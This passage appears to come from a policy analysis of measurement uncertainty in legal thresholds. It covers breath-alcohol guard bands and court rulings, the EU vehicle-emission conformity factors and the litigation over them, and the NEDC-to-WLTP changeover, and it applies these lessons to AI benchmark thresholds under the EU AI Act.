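Collecting the terms gives 0.9498x = 0.0843, so x is 0.0887, or about 0.089. The guard band is nearly 0.009 wide. A single sample would have to read 0.093, while a mean of 0.086 would be enough with four samples. A mean of 0.085 from two samples gives 91 percent confidence.

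The calculation ignores bias. Washington State Patrol's *Calculating the combined standard uncertainty of the Quality Assurance Procedure Solution* describes a fuller method, which corrects the mean for the instrument's bias and adds the uncertainty of the instrument, the calibration equipment and the reference solution. The difference in results can be large. In court papers from 2010, one driver had a mean of 0.085 and a 99 percent interval of 0.0731 to 0.0877. The centre of that interval is 0.0804, so the correction seems to have lowered the estimate by almost 0.005. If the interval is symmetric, the probability that this driver was over 0.08 was about 56 percent, compared with 91 percent under the 1999 formula.

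### Margins before prosecution

British prosecutors use a fixed margin instead of calculating an interval. The limit in England and Wales is 35 micrograms, but the Crown Prosecution Service does not prosecute a driver for exceeding it if the reading is below 40. Unlike the German speed deduction, the five-microgram margin does not reduce higher readings, so it affects whether a driver faces a charge but not how serious the charge is.

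The margin easily covers random error. If readings from British instruments scatter as much as Washington's did in 1999, one standard deviation near the limit is about 2.3 micrograms. A driver at exactly 35 would then produce two readings of 40 or more about twice in 10,000 tests. But a driver at 42, a fifth over the limit, would have at least one reading below 40 almost four times in ten and so avoid prosecution.

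The same five-microgram margin also has to cover variation in the ratio of blood alcohol to breath alcohol. At a ratio of 2,000, a breath reading of 40 corresponds to the blood limit of 80 milligrams, and according to the UK government only 0.5 percent of drivers have a lower ratio. For the few drivers at 2,000, that leaves no margin for instrument error. In 2012 the government nevertheless decided against raising the breath limit to 40 and the threshold for charges to 45. That change would have allowed for the ratio twice, and drivers just under the existing limit are already significantly impaired.

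A driver whose lower breath reading was no more than 50 could once replace it with a blood or urine test. In research from before police stations routinely had their own medical staff, about a quarter of these tests came out below the limit. Almost all of those drivers would have been over the limit at the time of the breath test, but their bodies had broken down alcohol while they waited for a doctor. A second test can check the first only if the driver's alcohol level is the same for both. By April 2015 the Act no longer included the right to a replacement test.

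In Scotland, where the limit is 22 micrograms, the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service's *Lord Advocate's guidelines on new generation breath test devices* contain separate instructions for readings below 27. That is again five micrograms above the limit, but five micrograms is 23 percent of the Scottish limit, instead of 14 percent. It may soon be a larger share of the limit in England and Wales too, because the government has announced plans to tighten the limit there, as Cooke reports in *Drivers warned not to drink at all*.

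Jones and Cowan report that some countries with a limit of 0.08 prosecute only above 0.09 or 0.10. The 0.09 threshold is close to the 0.089 from the Washington formula. Other authorities subtract 0.015 from the mean.

Italian law has several alcohol thresholds with different penalties, so a measurement error can put a driver in the wrong penalty band as well as on the wrong side of the limit. In *Variability of blood alcohol content (BAC) determinations* (2014), Zamengo, Frison and colleagues estimated an expanded uncertainty of 8 percent for blood tests and proposed a guard band at each threshold. If the standard uncertainty is 4 percent, a guard band for a 5 percent risk is 6.6 percent wide. A driver would then count as over the limit of 0.5 grams per litre only from about 0.533, and over the next threshold, 0.8, only from about 0.853. For drivers who are not allowed any alcohol, they chose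 a cut-off of 0.1, because no laboratory can show that a concentration is exactly zero.

A draft Italian Highway Code, approved by the Council of Ministers but not yet in force, would allow much less. The police would subtract 2 percent from every reading, according to *New Highway Code, alcohol behind the wheel* (O'Sullivan, 2026). A result of 0.51 would become 0.4998 and would not be penalised. If a breath test has the same relative uncertainty as the blood tests, a driver whose reading is just high enough to be penalised has only a 69 percent probability of being over the limit. The penalty between 0.5 and 0.8 is administrative, which makes such a small allowance easier to defend than it would be for a crime.

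### Courts that demand a stated uncertainty

A margin protects drivers but gives them no information about their own test. In 2010, three judges of the King County District Court in Washington State required prosecutors to give every defendant the confidence interval along with the reading. Under their *Order Suppressing Defendant's Breath-Alcohol Measurements*, a reading provided without the interval would be inadmissible if the defendant objected.

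The judges reasoned that jurors tend to trust a number from a machine and will treat it as final unless someone explains its limits. They called a reading without an interval "inherently misleading". They also relied on the constitutional duty to disclose evidence that might help the accused, as an interval reaching below 0.08 could. Earlier decisions in Nebraska and Hawaii had gone further in one respect. In the Hawaii case, two drivers had readings of 0.10 and 0.11, and the law presumed intoxication from 0.10. The court held that the state had not proved its case because the margin of error could put both drivers below that level. The King County order set no minimum reading and left the jury to weigh the interval.

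Compliance would have taken little work. The state laboratory already had a spreadsheet for the calculation and could have printed a table for each instrument at its yearly check. But it provided intervals only on request. In about ten months it calculated roughly 650 intervals, while the police carried out between 25,000 and 30,000 tests. The judges also found that the laboratory's three most senior officials could not work out a true alcohol level without the calculation, so ordinary defendants had little chance of doing so. The order came from a county trial court and did not settle the law for the state.

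In Michigan, the argument moved on to whether the stated uncertainty was sound. Barone reports that courts suppressed breath and blood results in two cases, *Jabrocki* and *Standhardt*, because the state had no valid uncertainty budget (a list of the sources of uncertainty and the size of each). The state then produced budgets. Barone argues in the State Appellate Defender Office's article that one budget could never cover every instrument and police department in Michigan.

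Part of this argument would also count against Washington's method, which used one formula statewide for every source of uncertainty except bias, which technicians measured separately for each instrument. Barone's point about the officers is stronger. An uncertainty budget covers only tests in which officers follow the procedure, and Michigan's courts routinely admitted results from tests in which they had not. If an officer skips the waiting period, the interval on the printout does not apply to that test.

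### Laws that make the reading the offence

Alaska's courts once gave drivers the full benefit of the margin of error. In a 1987 case about a revoked licence, the driver's reading was 0.10, then the limit. The officer had just tested the instrument twice with a sample of 0.103, getting 0.104 and 0.097. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the driver because applying even the smallest error in the driver's favour would have put the result under the limit. By 1993, the state in effect needed a reading of 0.11.

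In 1996 the legislature responded with a statute under which "working tolerance", another name for this margin, does not affect a prohibited result from an approved and properly calibrated instrument. In 1999 the state's court of appeals concluded that a driver's true alcohol level was no longer relevant if it was only slightly lower than the reading, so the reading itself had become the offence. Delaware has a similar law, under which courts must treat the result as the actual concentration regardless of any margin of error.

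The effect depends on how many samples the police take. Clark, a former Alaska public defender, notes that most states require two samples, while Alaska convicted people on one. The table uses the Washington formula to show how often drivers would meet the condition for conviction under different rules.

| True level | One reading of 0.08 or more | Two readings, both 0.08 or more | Mean of two at 0.089 or more |
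|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 15% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 0.078 | 34% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 0.082 | 65% | 43% | 3% |
| 0.085 | 83% | 69% | 14% |
| 0.090 | 97% | 94% | 60% |

Under a single-reading law, a driver whose true level is 0.078 would be convicted about one time in three, and a driver at 0.082 would avoid conviction about as often. Clark's main objection is that guilt then depends on luck, since a driver can blow 0.080 and then 0.070 a few minutes later.

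Clark also objects that the law prevents defendants from explaining the evidence. A woman might drink four bottles of beer in front of twenty witnesses and have a reading of 0.080 when she could not have been above 0.070. Alaska allows her to prove what she drank, but apparently does not allow her expert to explain that the reading fits her account because the instrument is imprecise. Criminal courts in the United States may not treat one fact as conclusive proof of another, so if the offence is having alcohol in the body, the jury must be free to doubt the reading.

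Another objection is that the Department of Public Safety, which approves the instruments, could widen the definition of the crime by approving a less accurate one. A driver with a reading of 0.109 raised this in 2000, when the limit was still 0.10. The court of appeals replied that the legislature had known the existing instrument for years and had accepted its tolerance of 0.01. That answer is reasonable for a familiar instrument but would not justify every later replacement.

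There is also a good case for such laws. A legislature is free to choose the limit, and prohibiting a reading of 0.08 has much the same effect as prohibiting a slightly lower true level and allowing for error. Trials become shorter because experts no longer argue over the third decimal place. A mistake near the limit also does less harm than it first appears, because danger rises gradually. The UK government cites research in which the risk of a fatal crash was at least six times the sober level for drivers with 50 to 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, and eleven times for those with 80 to 100. A driver at 78 is hardly safer than one at 82. But the same reasoning would justify openly setting a lower limit, which would give drivers fairer notice than a margin of error they may not raise in court.

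Courts have been reluctant to treat the reading itself as the offence. In 2002 Alaska's court of appeals admitted that it had not spoken "carefully enough" and described the test as evidence of the driver's alcohol level, though the legislature changed the law again in 2004. As of 2013, a defendant there still could not rely on the margin of error of a properly calibrated instrument. New York's highest court warned in 1986 that it might be unconstitutional to bar evidence that a driver's level was lower while driving. Courts in nine other states have read similar wording as creating at most a presumption. British courts also presume that the instrument works and that the driver had at least as much alcohol while driving as in the sample, but the driver may produce evidence to the contrary.

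### Applying the three answers to AI scores

Repeat sampling works for AI models with almost no change. If a model's score on a coding benchmark varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of the coding agents discussed earlier, the difference between two runs will have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A rule that rejects pairs of scores more than 6.4 points apart would discard only about three in a thousand pairs in which both runs worked properly, and it would catch a run in which a server had failed halfway through.

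The rule would not catch a fault that affects both runs equally. DeepSeek-R1 kept exceeding its text limit, and a second run with the same limit would probably have confirmed the first. Breath testers can detect such errors with the known air sample, but AI evaluators have no model of known ability to test.

Evaluators should also hesitate to copy the British practice of using the lower of two readings. A noisier test makes the lower result further below the true value on average, which would benefit a provider that wanted to stay below a threshold. The lower of two runs is on average 0.8 points too low when the standard deviation is 1.5 points, and 2.8 points too low when it is 5 points. A driver cannot make the police instrument noisier, but a provider that designs its own evaluation could make it noisier by using fewer questions. Averaging a fixed number of runs removes this incentive.

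A stated interval also transfers easily to AI evaluations, at least for random error. If the threshold is 40 percent and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the mean of two runs must reach 42.5 percent for 99 percent confidence that the model exceeds the threshold on those questions. With ten runs, the mean must reach only 41.1 percent. Regulators could collect repeated runs of many models and publish a formula like Washington's, so that nobody would have to estimate the scatter separately for each model.

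Such an interval can miss a bias like the one that, once corrected, lowered the driver's estimate from 0.085 to 0.0804. Washington's technicians could correct it because they knew the true concentration of their reference solution. Poor elicitation also biases an AI score, but nobody knows by how much, and an interval that ignores this bias will look more precise than the evidence allows. Barone's point about Michigan's officers also applies to AI tests, because an interval calculated for one scaffold and time limit is of little use for a test in which the evaluator changed either.

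The penalty for leaving out the interval would have to be different for AI providers. When a court excludes a breath reading because it lacks an interval, the prosecution loses evidence, so it has a reason to supply the interval. If a regulator excluded a provider's own score on the same grounds, a provider close to the threshold might prefer to leave the interval out. The regulator would do better to treat the report as incomplete and require a new test.

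An AI law modelled on Alaska's would impose duties whenever a model reached a given score under a prescribed procedure, such as the one in the Joint Research Centre study. Nobody could contest those duties by citing the margin of error. In some ways this would be fairer to companies than Alaska's law is to drivers. A provider can run the procedure before releasing a model, while few drivers can measure their breath alcohol accurately before they set off. The immediate consequence would also be a set of duties rather than a criminal conviction. Chance would still affect results near the threshold, but the procedure could reduce its effect by requiring the average of many runs and forbidding the provider to choose among them.

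However, Alaska's law applies only to a properly calibrated instrument, and an AI test cannot meet that condition. An inspector could confirm that the provider followed the procedure, but not that the procedure gives the right answer. Whoever writes the procedure would also decide which models the duties apply to, since a shorter text limit or a weaker scaffold can lower scores by many points. The Alaskan court could point to years of experience with the same instrument, whereas AI benchmarks often become too easy for new models within a year or two.

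The link between the reading and the danger is also much less stable for AI models. Alcohol affects drivers today as it did in 1996, so a reading of 0.08 still indicates about the same risk. A model's score under a fixed procedure can stay the same while users find better scaffolds and get far more out of it. Developers can also train a model to do well on the prescribed questions without making it more capable elsewhere. In both cases the duty would apply to the wrong models, even though it would still be certain which models it covered.

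A presumption, like the one in British drink-driving law, would allow providers and regulators to correct such mistakes. The score would normally decide the matter, but the provider could present evidence that it was misleadingly high, or the regulator that it was misleadingly low. The EU's AI Act already treats training compute roughly this way. Making the score conclusive would prevent those disputes only until the next six-monthly revision of the tests, when providers and regulators could raise them again.

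## Vehicle emissions: conformity factors and the dispute over who may set them

German police allow for measurement error by lowering the driver's reading. When the European Union began testing car exhaust on public roads, the European Commission instead raised the highest permitted reading by multiplying the emission limit by a conformity factor. The two methods can give the same result. But the European Parliament and the Council had set the emission limit in law, and three cities went to court to argue that the Commission had no power to raise it.

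### From the laboratory to the road

Until 2017, a new car model had to meet the limits only in a laboratory, where it followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues (2018) report in *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* that Euro 3 diesel cars emitted about twice as much nitrogen oxide on the road as in the laboratory, and Euro 5 diesels three to four times as much. The first Euro 6 diesels typically emitted three to seven times the permitted 80 mg/km on the road. A car at five times the limit emits 400 mg/km, more than twice the 180 mg/km that the older Euro 5 standard allowed.

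The laboratory's driving pattern was partly to blame, because it was gentler and more artificial than real traffic. Some manufacturers had also installed defeat devices, which weaken the emission controls outside the test. The Commission had set up a working group on road testing in January 2011, more than four years before the Volkswagen scandal. Road tests became a condition of type approval for new models in September 2017.

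For a road test, technicians fit a portable emissions measurement system to the car. It includes a gas analyser, a flow meter on the exhaust pipe and a satellite positioning receiver. The drive takes between an hour and a half and two hours, with roughly equal time in towns, on country roads and on motorways. The emissions per kilometre are

E = k × Σ(cᵢ × qᵢ) / d,

where cᵢ is the concentration of nitrogen oxides in second i, qᵢ is the mass of exhaust flowing in that second, d is the distance driven and k is a constant for the fuel. An error in the concentration, the flow or the distance therefore carries straight through to the result.

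Emissions are easier to measure in a laboratory, where technicians collect diluted exhaust in bags and measure each bag once, immediately after calibrating the analyser. A portable analyser has to measure every second for up to two hours while the car shakes and the temperature changes. During that time its zero point can drift, so that it shows a few parts per million of nitrogen oxides in clean air. According to Giechaskiel and colleagues, a drift of 5 parts per million from the start of the drive adds up to 15 mg/km to the result for most cars, and 20 to 25 mg/km for the largest engines or in town traffic. A car that emits 80 mg/km could then show 100 or more.

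### What the conformity factor contained

The Commission dealt with this by setting a conformity factor, a number by which it multiplied the laboratory limit to get the highest result permitted on the road. The factor for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars has changed as follows.

| Stage | Factor | Highest permitted road result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary factor, from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
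| Final factor as first adopted, never applied | 1.5 | 120 mg/km |
| Final factor as revised, from January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e stage, from September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

The law defined the final factor as 1 plus a margin for the additional uncertainty of the portable equipment. That margin was initially 0.5 (40 mg/km). The temporary factor included another 0.6 (48 mg/km), which the Commission had more trouble explaining. The Commission told the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, that results also vary with the route, the weather and the traffic. The Joint Research Centre had suggested a temporary factor between 1.6 and 2.2, based on modelling.

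But the recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016), which introduced the road test, give a different reason for having two phases: to let manufacturers adapt gradually. The details of the temporary factor fit that reason better. Manufacturers had to request the factor of 2.1 and could use it only until a date fixed in advance. Routes and weather vary as much after that date as before it, yet the final factor made no allowance for them. The Commission expected the variation to shrink once manufacturers designed cars for road tests, which is plausible, since a car's emissions will vary less between summer and winter if its controls work properly in the cold. But that reduction would come from improving the cars, so an allowance for cars that have not yet improved is a concession to their makers.

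The size of the factor also resulted from bargaining. DieselNet's *EU court rejects “excessively high” RDE NOx limits* (2018) reports that the Commission first proposed 1.6 and 1.2, which would have allowed 128 and then 96 mg/km. The campaign group T&E blames national governments for the higher figure. Even the 0.5 for instruments exceeded the Joint Research Centre's 2015 estimate of the additional uncertainty, which was 0.3, with 0.2 from drift and 0.1 from everything else. That estimate used engines of up to 3 litres and assumed that drift built up gradually, so 0.5 also allowed for larger engines and sudden drift. Of the 88 mg/km that the temporary factor added to the limit, the 2015 estimate therefore supported 24, the allowance for larger engines and sudden drift accounted for 16, and the other 48 had little to do with the instruments.

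Even so, the road test led to cleaner cars. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) covers 117 cars that its staff had driven on the road since 2015. Many diesels approved before the road test emitted far more than their laboratory limit, in some cases several grams per kilometre. The roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules all stayed within their road limits. T&E's analysis of carmakers' data suggests that most cars did not need the allowance, since 87 percent in one year met the limits without it.

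### How the Joint Research Centre revised the margin

The Commission had to review the margin every year as the equipment improved. For the 2017 review, Giechaskiel and colleagues developed a method that could be reused in later reviews. They listed each source of error, took its size from the equipment's legal specification and checked that figure against data. The data came from technical institutes, instrument makers, carmakers and the road tests of nine member states. The two main collections had 162 and 227 tests in which they could examine drift.

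Most components went into one sum of squares. The flow meter contributed 10 percent for accuracy and 2 percent each for drift and non-linearity. The analyser contributed 2 percent each for accuracy, calibration gas and drift at the top of its range, and 1 percent for non-linearity. Distance added 4 percent. Together this gives

√(10² + 2² + 2² + 2² + 2² + 2² + 1² + 4²) = √137 = 11.7 percent,

or 9.4 mg/km at the limit of 80. They added 3 percent for imperfect timing between the instruments and subtracted 3 percent for the laboratory's own uncertainty, because the margin should cover only what the road test adds. These two cancel.

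Zero drift added a further fixed number of milligrams per kilometre. If the drift grew steadily to the permitted 5 parts per million, it added 10 mg/km, bringing the total to 19.4 mg/km, or 24 percent of the limit. If the full drift was present from the start, it added up to 25 mg/km, bringing the total to 34.4 mg/km, or 43 percent. The Commission put the higher figure into law, so the margin of 0.43 was based on the worst permitted drift in the most sensitive cars. The average drift in the tests was below 0.5 parts per million.

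The review process also improved the instruments. In 2016, makers of portable systems supported halving the permitted zero drift, and the Commission lowered it from an effective 10 parts per million to 5, which then justified a smaller margin.

The Joint Research Centre measured analyser drift in real driving during 2018 and 2019, in the campaign described in its *Real Driving Emissions*, and the estimated margin fell to 0.32. The next review, in 2020, used more than 550 tests and arrived at 0.23. DieselNet's *JRC releases updated assessment on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2021) attributes the reduction to a flow meter uncertainty of 7.5 percent in town driving, instead of 10, and to a different treatment of zero drift. Giechaskiel and colleagues had already pointed out that drift, if it proved to be random, should be combined with the other uncertainties as the square root of the sum of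 squares. With their figures for gradual drift, √(9.4² + 10²) is 13.7 mg/km, which would have made the margin 0.17 instead of 0.24.

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility* notes that the margin in the regulation was still 0.43 when the Joint Research Centre published the figure of 0.23. The margin stayed at 0.43 until September 2023. The next table shows the effect of such a delay, with 0.23 treated as an expanded uncertainty (so u is 9.2 mg/km) and differences between routes ignored.

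| True emissions | Chance of passing, factor 1.43 | Factor 1.23 | Factor 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 mg/km | almost 100% | almost 100% | 97% |
| 80 mg/km | almost 100% | 98% | 81% |
| 90 mg/km | almost 100% | 82% | 41% |
| 100 mg/km | 94% | 43% | 10% |
| 110 mg/km | 68% | 10% | 0.8% |

Under the old factor, a car 25 percent over the limit passed 94 percent of the time, although the equipment was accurate enough to catch it more than half the time. The present factor of 1.10 is smaller than the 2020 estimate supports. Unless the instruments have improved further, a car exactly at the limit now fails about one test in five, and a careful manufacturer will aim for 70 mg/km or less. The estimates also lack a firm basis. MetroPEMS (2023), a European research project on these instruments, began from the observation that portable systems had not been metrologically validated.

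### The case brought by Paris, Brussels and Madrid

The three cities restrict traffic to reduce air pollution, and they objected that the factors let cars over the Euro 6 limit count as Euro 6 cars. A 2007 regulation of the Parliament and the Council set the limit of 80 mg/km and let the Commission lay down test procedures and change "non-essential elements", as is common for technical detail. The General Court of the European Union annulled the factors in December 2018, according to its *Press Release No 198/18* (2018).

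In the full judgment, *Ville de Paris κατά Επιτροπής* (CURIA), the court considered the limit the central element of the regulation, since the other provisions exist to enforce the emission limits. It also noted that the regulation expressly required the Commission to recalibrate the limits for particles but contained no such requirement for nitrogen oxides. The judges concluded that Parliament and Council had kept the decision on nitrogen oxides for themselves.

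The regulation also requires cars to respect the limits in normal use. Road tests are meant to represent normal use, so their limit had to be 80 mg/km. The Commission had in effect changed that limit by allowing 168 and later 120 mg/km.

The Commission replied that the limit still applied in full in the laboratory and that the factors only made road results comparable with laboratory results. On appeal, it accused the General Court of confusing the method for checking a limit with the limit itself. A car had to pass both tests, so adding the road test could not have weakened the requirements. DieselNet similarly argued that an emission limit has no meaning apart from its test procedure. In practice, 168 mg/km on the road was much harder to meet than 80 mg/km in the old laboratory test, and manufacturers had to fit better catalysts to meet it.

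In *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 10 June 2021*, the independent advice that the higher court receives before some judgments, Bobek (2021) accepted that the road test had probably reduced pollution. But he compared the new rules with the law as it stood in 2016, not with the cars on sale that year. The law already limited emissions to 80 mg/km in normal use. After manufacturers were found to be breaking it, the Commission adopted a rule that tolerated part of the excess.

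The General Court would have been more willing to accept a correction to the measurements. It reasoned that multiplying the limit necessarily changes it, whereas adjusting the reading for known instrument errors does not, provided the margin is narrow enough for a reasonably reliable check. This distinction has little arithmetical basis, since a reading of 120 passes whether officials multiply the limit of 80 by 1.5 or divide the reading by 1.5, and the court itself converted a margin of 50 percent of the limit into 33 percent of the reading. The requirement that the margin be narrow is more substantive, and the court found that 0.5 was too wide even if the Commission did have the power to correct for uncertainty.

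The judges illustrated this with a car that measured 120 mg/km on the road. The car might really emit 120, or only 80 if the instrument had erred upwards by the full margin, or 160 if it had erred downwards. They concluded that such a result could not show whether the car met the standard. A probability calculation strengthens their case. The car passes the road test, but if 40 mg/km is two standard deviations and nothing else is known about the car, the chance that it emits 80 mg/km or less, and so meets the limit, is Φ((80 − 120)/20), or about 2 percent.

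Every guarded rejection has this consequence, including the German deduction for speeding, which protects drivers from undeserved fines. The case for guarded rejection is weaker in type approval, because one wrong pass covers every car built to the design, and a manufacturer can protect itself by designing cars to emit somewhat less than the limit.

The court rejected the extra 0.6. It reasoned that if results depend on the route, the remedy is to prescribe a more representative route or run more tests, and the Commission had already taken years and some 120 pages to specify the drive. The Commission gave the example of a car that might do better on a summer afternoon in Estonia than on a winter morning in Luxembourg, and the judges answered that the limit is the same in both countries.

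The court delayed the annulment, keeping the factors in force for up to twelve months after the end of any appeal. Without any factor, approval authorities might have disagreed about whether the limit on the road was 80 mg/km or whether there was no limit at all.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. Bobek advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeals, but in January 2022 it set the judgment aside and ruled the actions inadmissible because the cities lacked standing. Under EU law a city can challenge a general rule only if the rule directly affects its legal position. The General Court had found that this rule did, because a directive forbade member states to restrict the "circulation on the road" of approved cars. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022), those words concern access to the market and leave cities free to limit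 local traffic to protect the environment. The Court of Justice did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to multiply the limit.

### Euro 6e and Euro 7

While the appeal was pending, the Commission tried to settle the matter through legislation. DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the road test, describes the Commission's June 2019 proposal, under which Parliament and the Council would themselves reinstate the factors and authorize the Commission to lower them each year. Parliament wanted the factors to end by 30 September 2022, after which only the raw road result would count. The Council thought the instruments were still too inaccurate for that. The two had not agreed by April 2021.

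The Euro 6e rules then changed both the form and the size of the allowance. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Regulation amending Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2022), a draft of those rules, requires the final road result to stay within the Euro 6 limit itself and turns the former conformity factor into an error margin for the portable equipment. With a margin of 0.10, a reading of 88 mg/km still corresponds to the limit of 80, but the allowance now adjusts the measurement instead of the limit. This is close to what the General Court had recommended, though its judgment no longer had any force.

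Experts preparing the next standard, Euro 7, expected to base its limits on road measurements from the start. Nobody would then need to convert between road and laboratory results, and the limits could include an allowance for uncertainty. The regulation that Parliament and Council adopted in 2024 kept the diesel car limit at 80 mg/km.

### A shrinking margin for AI tests

A benchmark rule for AI models could adapt the "1 + margin" approach by using a threshold plus a published margin. The margin would cover named sources of uncertainty, and a scientific body would recalculate it at fixed intervals. Under the scoring rule from the Joint Research Centre's outside study, for example, enlarging the small science test to 2,000 questions would narrow the guard band from 0.21 to about 0.12. Listing the sources of error would show which improvements were worth making, as it did with zero drift.

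An AI regulator would need the power to raise the margin as well as lower it, whereas the Commission's 2019 proposal for cars allowed only reductions. Experience with portable analysers accumulates because they keep measuring the same gas. AI evaluators have to replace their tests as models become too capable for them, and the new tests often contain fewer and longer tasks, so they may need a larger margin. The regulator would also have to act faster than the Commission did between 2021 and 2023, because many benchmarks stop being useful in less than the two and a half years that delay lasted.

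The emissions margin also had a narrower purpose than an AI margin would, since it covered only the uncertainty that a road test adds to that of a laboratory test. Technicians could check a portable system by running it alongside laboratory equipment on the same car. In 96 percent of 178 such checks, the results agreed within the permitted 15 mg/km or 15 percent. Evaluators could likewise run a quick test and a thorough one on the same models and publish how much the results differ. That would show how much uncertainty the quick test adds, but there would still be no reference to check the thorough test against.

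If legislators want to give AI companies time to adapt, they can set a later starting date or a temporary threshold and call it that. The extra 0.6 went wrong partly because the Commission defended it as measurement uncertainty. Statisticians could then attack it, and better instruments could not reduce it.

Multiplying the threshold is a bad idea for most AI scores. Zero mg/km means no nitrogen oxides, so raising a limit by half adds the same amount of gas whether it is measured in milligrams or grams. The zero on the outside study's scale is arbitrary, because its formula ends by subtracting 5.25, which doesn't affect the order of the models. With that constant, the threshold is 0.99, and a factor of 1.10 raises it to 1.09. Without it, the threshold is 6.24, and the same factor raises it to 6.86, or 1.61 on the original scale. Qwen2.5-72B, which scores 1.11, would have extra duties in the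 first case but not in the second.

A factor also treats percentages of correct answers inconsistently, even though they start at zero. Multiplying a threshold of 80 percent correct by 1.10 gives 88 percent. The same threshold is an error rate of 20 percent, and dividing that by 1.10 gives 18.2 percent, or 81.8 percent correct. A threshold of 95 percent correct would rise to 104.5 percent, which no model can reach.

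A factor does work for quantities such as training compute, and perhaps for METR's time horizons, which are lengths of time. If the lower end of an interval is typically 5/12 of the estimate, as with the 5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a regulator who wanted the whole interval to lie above 8 hours would wait for an estimate of about 19 hours. For other scores, a margin of a fixed number of points avoids the problem of the zero. American regulators use an additive allowance for truck engines. Giechaskiel and colleagues' figures show why that can be better even for exhaust. Because drift adds a fixed number of milligrams, their worst-case margin rises from 17 percent at a limit of 500 mg/km to 43 percent at 80 and 54 percent at 60.

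### Article 51(3) of the AI Act

The Commission lost in 2018 because no provision let it change the limit for nitrogen oxides, but the AI Act does let it change the thresholds for models with systemic risk. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must adopt delegated acts to amend those thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. This provision resembles the clause on particles that the General Court contrasted with the rules on nitrogen oxides. If the Commission doubled the compute threshold to 2×10^25 operations in a delegated act, challengers could not use the cities' main argument against it.

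However, the Commission can change the threshold only by delegated act, and its 2025 guidelines are not one. Their 30 percent accuracy requirement is unobjectionable because it leaves the threshold at 10^25. If the Commission had used the guidelines to require notification only from a reported 1.43×10^25, to allow for errors in the estimate, it would have done what the General Court condemned by applying a higher limit in practice while leaving the number in the law unchanged.

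The power's purpose also limits its use. Developments such as better algorithms and cheaper hardware justify a new threshold, but France and Germany's wish to relieve local firms does not, unless the Commission can also show that models just above 10^25 no longer match the most advanced ones. An allowance for noisy benchmarks falls between these cases, and would be easiest to defend if the Commission included it in a benchmark rule added under Article 51(3) and derived the margin from published data.

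Delegated acts, including those under Article 51(3), may not alter the essential elements of a law. By letting the Commission amend the compute figure, Parliament and Council evidently treated the figure as a detail. The essential element is more likely to be the principle that models with high-impact capabilities are subject to extra duties. Bobek's reasoning would apply to a very generous margin here. Technical parameters are individually non-essential, but if they are lenient enough they can defeat the rule they are supposed to check. Suppose a benchmark rule exempted every model that scored less than 0.5 above the reference model. Many models that match the most advanced ones would be exempt, although the Act defines the class by that comparison.

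Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated act before it takes effect, but the act can still be unlawful if neither objects. Neither had blocked the conformity factors, yet the General Court held that the Commission lacked the power to adopt them.

It is less clear who would bring the case. A provider brought into the class by a new rule could probably show that the rule affected its legal position. People worried about an exempted model would have to show a direct effect, which Paris, Brussels and Madrid failed to do, and unlike those cities they have no traffic powers to cite. Bobek warned that strict standing rules may leave the regulated industry as the only private party able to sue, which gives the Commission a reason to adopt rules that the industry likes. Member states, Parliament and the Council can sue without showing a direct effect, but Germany and Hungary supported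 the Commission in the emissions case.

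## Comparing results across tests: traceability and the change from NEDC to WLTP

Conformity factors linked two tests of the same car, one in a laboratory and one on the road. Technicians could compare the results because they calibrated both gas analysers with gases of known concentration. The results were traceable, meaning that a chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty, connected both to a shared reference.

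Suppose a national institute prepares a reference gas with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 percent. A supplier uses it to certify cylinders, which adds 1 percent, and a laboratory calibrates its analyser with a cylinder, which adds 2 percent. The laboratory's results have an uncertainty of √(0.5² + 1² + 2²), or 2.3 percent. A second laboratory buys from another supplier that relies on the same institute. The institute's error affects both laboratories equally and cancels when their results are compared, so the difference between the results has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1² + 2²)), or 3.2 percent. Readings of 78 and 81 milligrams for the same exhaust are compatible, but readings of 70 and 90 mean that at least one laboratory has made a mistake.

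With such chains in place, a regulator can accept results from any competent laboratory, and a manufacturer gains little by looking for a lenient one. But traceability only guarantees that laboratories use consistent units. Two laboratories with perfect instruments will still report different emissions if they drive the car differently. The European Union had this problem in 2017, when it changed the driving pattern in its laboratory test for carbon dioxide.

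### A new test with old targets

The old test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), lasts about 20 minutes and covers 11 kilometres at gentle speeds. Its successor, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), lasts 30 minutes and covers 23 kilometres, with harder acceleration and a higher top speed. Most cars emit more carbon dioxide per kilometre in the new test. The WLTP began to replace the NEDC on 1 September 2017, according to Europalov's *CO2-utslippsstandarder for personbiler*.

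EU law gives each manufacturer a target for the average emissions of its new cars. Legislators had set the target for the whole European fleet at 95 grams per kilometre with NEDC results in mind. If officials had compared WLTP results with that target, they would have tightened it without a vote by Parliament and Council.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017), authorities therefore continued to use NEDC values from 2017 to 2020 to decide whether a manufacturer had met its target, and switched to WLTP values in 2021. They recorded the WLTP values of all new cars from 2018, so they had figures on both scales for three years.

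Testing every type of car with both tests would have been expensive. The Commission instead supplied CO2MPAS, a program that uses measurements from a WLTP test to simulate what the same car would have emitted in the NEDC test. The approval authority or its testing laboratory ran the program. If the laboratory had tested a car twice, it had to enter the results with the higher emissions. From 2020, hybrids had to take a physical NEDC test instead.

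Under the regulation, the Commission could release a new version of the program each September, and authorities could keep using the old one for up to two months. Each signed report had to state the program version and the computer's operating system. Earlier results remained valid after a new release, so an update would not change the figure for a car already on sale.

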